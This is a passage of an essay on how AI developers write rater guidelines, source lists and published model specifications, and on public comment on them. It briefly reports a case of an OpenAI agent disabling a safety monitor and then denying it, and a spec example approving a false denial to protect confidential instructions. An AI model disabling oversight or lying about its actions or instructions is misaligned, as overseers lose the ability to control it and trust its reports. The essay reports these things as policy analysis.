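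A model developer could combine Wikipedia's linked record with NewsGuard's practice of contacting publishers first. It would also need to separate copyright restrictions from judgments of reliability. Wikipedia editors blacklisted the Heritage Foundation in 2025, partly to protect themselves after reports that the think tank planned to identify anonymous editors. Someone who saw only the word "blacklisted" might similarly assume the decision was entirely about accuracy.

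This is how an entry for *The Lancet*, which Surge banned, might look. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reliability | High for medical research |
| Permission to use | Raters may not open or copy the site, because it has opted out of AI training |
| Instruction for comparisons | Do not mark an answer down for citing it |
| Evidence | Link to the opt-out file and the reliability assessment |
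| Decision | Name of the responsible team, date and previous rating |
| Next review | Six months later, or sooner if the opt-out changes |

The instruction for comparisons prevents a model from learning to distrust the journal because of a copyright restriction. Raters might still be unable to check the citation, in which case the developer would have to discard the comparison or find someone with lawful access to check it.

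For a reliability ban, an appeal could work like this:

1. The developer sends the outlet the proposed rating, the criteria and the evidence, and gives it a few weeks to reply.
2. The original reviewer publishes a decision that answers the outlet's main points.
3. If the outlet appeals, someone who did not make the decision and does not report to the original reviewer examines the record.
4. The developer publishes the result, updates the instructions and tells its raters what changed.
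5. It finds the demonstrations and labels affected by the old rating, and corrects or removes them before the next round of training.

The fifth step works only if the developer has recorded which version of the list applied to each demonstration and label. If retraining has to wait, the developer could correct the model's search settings in the meantime.

An urgent case, such as a hacked news site, may justify a ban before the outlet has had time to reply. The developer could let such a ban expire unless a reviewer confirms it. An opt-out needs a simpler procedure, since the only questions are whether the site's owner refused permission and whether the owner has changed their mind.

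### Lobbying and gaming the criteria

The workload would depend mainly on the size of the list. If one outlet in 20 appealed each year and each appeal took ten hours, appeals for a list the size of Surge's, which has 181 entries, would take about 90 hours a year. NewsGuard has rated 12,765 websites. At the same rate, its appeals would take about 6,400 hours a year, or more than three full-time jobs.

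Appeals can also introduce bias, because outlets rarely complain that a rating is too generous. Suppose a developer rates 50 outlets too low and 50 too high. If appeals correct 40 of the low ratings and none of the high ones, errors fall from 100 to 60, but 50 of the remaining 60 are ratings that are too high. Large publishers, which can afford lawyers, would probably benefit most. Letting readers and raters challenge high ratings would help, as would reviewing some entries at random.

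Newsmax took its complaint about NewsGuard to regulators and Congress, so an internal appeal process would not stop an outlet from lobbying elsewhere. With a public record, readers could at least see whether a rating changed after new evidence or after political pressure. The developer should log contacts from officials and advertisers along with the outlet's appeal. It may have to withhold some evidence, such as the name of a confidential source, but it can still publish the reason for its decision.

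Sites can also change their practices to fit published criteria. NewsGuard reports that nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated have done so to get a higher score. Many of these changes help readers find out who owns a site or who wrote an article, but disclosure does not make the articles accurate. A site that fails NewsGuard's first two tests and all four on transparency, but passes the other three, would score 35. It could then raise its score to 60 by naming its owners, editors and writers and labeling its advertising, while still publishing as many false stories as before.

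In practice, such a site might also lose the points for corrections, because NewsGuard denies them to sites that repeatedly leave significant false claims uncorrected. It also gives no credit for corrections made only because of its review. Google faces the same problem with invented author profiles, and in its manual it instructs raters to give pages that use them the lowest quality rating.

A developer could publish its standards but keep secret which articles it will check. After each review, it could disclose which articles it checked so that the outlet could dispute the findings, then choose new ones for the next review. It could also require an outlet to pass the accuracy test whatever its total score.

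## Published specifications and public comment on them

The most detailed official rules that users can read are OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution and a draft code that Microsoft published in September 2026. Raters may work from narrower instructions that never become public.

### Contested facts and political balance

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its models should approach questions objectively by default but can take a side when a user asks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. Naming a candidate in Convovo's election test would therefore not in itself break the new rule, though naming Democrats almost every time is hard to call objective.

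The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*), so the examples in the October 2025 version are probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's thinking. In that version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to give straightforward answers where no valid opposing view exists and to avoid "false neutrality", and it treated refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "a form of agenda". A model asked about Tiananmen Square should describe the 1989 massacre and China's censorship of it, though a Chinese developer could hardly allow its model to give that answer.

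Some of OpenAI's examples resemble xAI's leaked ones. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the approved answer is "Absolutely!" An answer that dwells on marginalised communities is a violation, much as Grok's remark about systemic racism was under xAI's guidelines. Both companies also wrote an example about misgendering and nuclear war. Unlike xAI, OpenAI published its examples, so anyone can read them and object to them.

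Political balance is only a default. In another example, a company building on OpenAI's model tells it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model should comply even though the user may not know about the instruction. Facts have more protection from users' opinions, because the factual part of an answer should not change with how someone phrases the question, which in effect requires the model's beliefs to be consistent.

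*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says Claude should by default give balanced information where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Claude should generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, but should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Both companies separate settled questions from contested ones, but neither lists which questions are settled or which outlets are reliable.

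Microsoft's draft code of conduct puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027, so outsiders could object before Microsoft trained any model on it.

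### Training and revision

Anthropic wrote the constitution mainly for Claude to read. Anthropic also uses the text directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses, as Azar reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* describes experiments that tested this approach. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it. It can only do this for guidance it knows about, and it says it did not know about Surge's source list.

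OpenAI wrote most of the Spec as instructions to the model, but says its main audience is human. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants without setting out the whole training process or "every internal policy distinction". Much of the work of writing it is simplifying existing internal policies. Readers therefore see a summary, which may omit rules that decide a rater's choice.

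Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's published specification, and a group from several departments approves the final text. The company keeps dated versions and a public changelog. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also summarise some revisions, such as one in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. InstructGPT had tended to accept such premises.

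A changelog informs readers only as well as it describes the changes. OpenAI said the October 2026 update retired most of its style guidance. Mowshowitz found that the retired text included much of two sections titled "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and argued that loving humanity is not a matter of style. He could make this objection because the full text of both versions was public. He also found an entry recording that the rule on controlling side effects had moved from the highest level of authority to one that users can override.

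Anthropic's procedure for changing Claude's constitution is less clear. Mowshowitz complained in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that the constitution does not explain who is in charge of changes or who has to approve them. He accepted that it was too early to make the text hard to amend.

### One principle and two rater rules

OpenAI's rule against false neutrality shows how much a specification can leave to the working documents. Suppose one country's health agency recommends routine breast screening from age 40, while a comparable country's agency recommends it from 50. A 45-year-old woman in the first country asks whether she should be screened. Answer A says yes and cites her country's agency. Answer B explains that the two agencies disagree and why.

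A contractor could turn the principle into either of these invented rules:

- If the user's national health agency has made a recommendation, treat the question as settled. Mark down answers that present it as open.
- If the agencies of comparable countries disagree, treat the question as open. Mark down answers that give only one agency's recommendation.

Both rules satisfy the Spec, because each requires raters to be direct about settled questions and balanced about open ones. But raters would choose A under the national rule and B under the comparative rule. With 80% compliance and β = 1, as in the earlier health-agency example, the trained model would give A 80% of the time under the national rule and 20% under the comparative one.

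Gold labels based on either rule would hide the difference from outsiders, because the records would show high agreement. The company could present that agreement as evidence that its raters understood the Spec.

OpenAI says a public text helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. That works when a model contradicts the text, but a user who received answer A could not call it a bug and would have no published rule to dispute.

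### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind. Training can also teach something that conflicts with the Spec, miss unusual situations, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. Constantin notes that a week before the October 2026 version came out, OpenAI disclosed a case in which its own agent got rid of a safety monitor and afterwards denied it.

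In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. The company reports broad improvement across successive models, but says a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. With so few examples for each statement, a model could pass a question about breast screening and fail a similar one about prostate cancer.

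In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran an outside audit of 16 models from six developers. They extracted more than 100 statements from the developers' specifications, generated prompts to test each one, and had each developer's own models judge the answers. Compliance differed by up to 20% between providers. They reasoned that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by that developer's models. This is a minimal test, since a model and a judge trained on the same hidden guideline could share its mistakes.

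In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the rules themselves. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and gave them to 12 leading models. The models differed significantly in over 70,000 cases. Requests on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed with one another were 5 to 13 times as likely to produce frequent violations of the Spec. Disagreement between models can therefore help identify passages that conflict or leave too much open to interpretation.

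The researchers also asked three AI graders whether answers complied with the Spec. The graders agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.42). OpenAI's standard is that one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. Both studies tested models and specifications from 2025, so their figures may not hold for current ones.

OpenAI settles some conflicts in advance by ranking its rules. In the October 2025 version, honesty was a default, while protecting confidential instructions was a fixed rule. Lying was preferable to revealing a secret, though refusing to answer was better than either. In one example, OpenAI confidentially tells a model never to use the word "delve". When a user quotes the start of that instruction and asks whether the model has seen it recently, the approved reply is "NO".

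The same ranking could matter for source lists. If a confidential system prompt banned certain news outlets and a user guessed at its wording, the model could falsely deny that the guess was right. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, but it could argue that a ban made for copyright reasons does not break that promise.

Other conflicts remain for the model or the rater to resolve. Mowshowitz points out that the Spec's five values often conflict, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what to do in difficult cases. Easy examples would be a particular problem if contractors reused them, because raters tend to copy the examples they see. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says that independent advice on writing these documents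 is also scarce, and lists eight open problems.

### Asking the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI used Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Polis divides participants into groups that tend to vote alike. It then scores each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the groups:

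score = [(a₁ + 1) / (n₁ + 2)] × [(a₂ + 1) / (n₂ + 2)]

Here a₁ is the number of people in group 1 who agreed with the statement and n₁ is the number who voted on it; a₂ and n₂ are the same counts for group 2. The added 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme score. With many votes, a statement supported by 90% of one group and 30% of the other scores about 0.27. One supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36, although the average support is the same. The method favours rules that both groups can accept, so it tends to leave out the disputes where raters most need instructions.

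The researchers removed some statements, combined similar ones and rewrote the rest as principles for an AI grader. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's constitution. The public put more weight on objectivity than Anthropic did, and one of the public's principles was to provide "balanced and objective information that reflects all sides". Taken literally, that would require a model to present the case for false claims, such as that the Earth is flat.

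Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics and had similar political leanings, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of nine kinds of social stereotype. Changing the written principles can therefore change some of a model's judgments, though models did the grading in this case. Anthropic did not adopt the whole public constitution, but it later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to Claude 3's constitution.

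In OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project, more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked answers to prompts on value-laden subjects and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI used the participants' reasons to draft possible changes to the Spec, which its staff reviewed.

Participants mostly agreed with the Spec. In September 2025, OpenAI made several edits based on their input. It declined to allow large-scale tailoring of political content to particular audiences, because of the risk of targeting, and postponed allowing erotica for adults.

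In Coyne's terms, both companies treated the public as evidence rather than an authority, since they kept the right to reject what people chose. That is defensible because a sample of 1,000 people can't represent all of a chatbot's users. But neither project let the public set the rules in contractors' guides, where someone has to decide what counts as a settled question or a reliable source.

### What companies disclose about raters

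The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 indicators of openness. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and xAI 14. The set of companies and the indicators both changed between the two editions, so part of the fall may not reflect greater secrecy.

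A company's total score is weak evidence of how much it discloses about its rater guidelines, because the index also covers subjects such as computing power and the effects of models after release. The first edition, in 2023, had a separate group of indicators on data labour, including whether a company disclosed the instructions it gave to people who created its data. The ten companies in that edition averaged 17% of the points in this group, compared with 37% overall.

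Scientists who publish datasets usually describe how people labelled them. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) examined 4,041 papers describing datasets. Of those that involved human labelling, 97.1% described the process, though even a brief description counted. The full instructions get less attention. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) compared five schemes for documenting datasets and found that only two, including its own, covered the guidelines for annotators.

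### Whether to publish contractor guides

Companies have serious reasons for keeping guides secret. Raters who know the answers used to check their work can pass the checks without reading the tasks, and websites can adjust their pages to fit the criteria for a trusted source. Rivals could copy a rulebook that took years to refine. A precise account of which weapons questions a model should refuse could help someone phrase one so that the model answers it.

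These reasons apply to different parts of a guide. Gold answers should stay secret while they are in use, and so should detailed rules about weapons. Publishing a rule on how to describe abortion or which health agency to trust poses little such danger. Google has published its manual for search raters for years and still uses it, which suggests that a company can tolerate some gaming. Competition is a better reason to withhold a long guide to good programming answers than to withhold a page on political balance.

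A duty to publish rater guidelines could also make labels less consistent and no easier to inspect. A company that expects journalists to read its guide may replace detailed rules with vague ones, or give the details aloud, as OpenAI did in its weekly meetings with raters. Raters given short definitions tend to apply their own opinions, as they did in the hate speech experiment. The duty would have to cover later clarifications as well as the main document.

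Redaction would solve most of the safety problem. A company could publish its rules on facts, politics and sources, marking each removal and giving the reason. Only an auditor with the full guide could check whether the removals were justified. The auditor could also look for rules in the guide that contradict the public specification or settle questions it leaves open.

Publishing a guide six months after it takes effect would make it less useful to rivals and to anyone trying to game it. For a product such as ChatGPT, where the reviewer on Project Lily described constant changes, much of the text might be out of date by then. The delay would be too long for instructions on a coming election, since voters would read them after the vote. Companies could publish those instructions immediately and delay the rest.

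Access for auditors protects secrets best but gives outsiders the least information for challenging the rules. An auditor can confirm that raters followed the national rule on breast screening, but doctors and patients should judge whether the rule is good, and they would need to read it to do so. Mandatory disclosure to regulators has the same weakness. The case for publication is therefore strongest for rules that decide what a model presents as true, balanced or reliable, along with the dates they changed.
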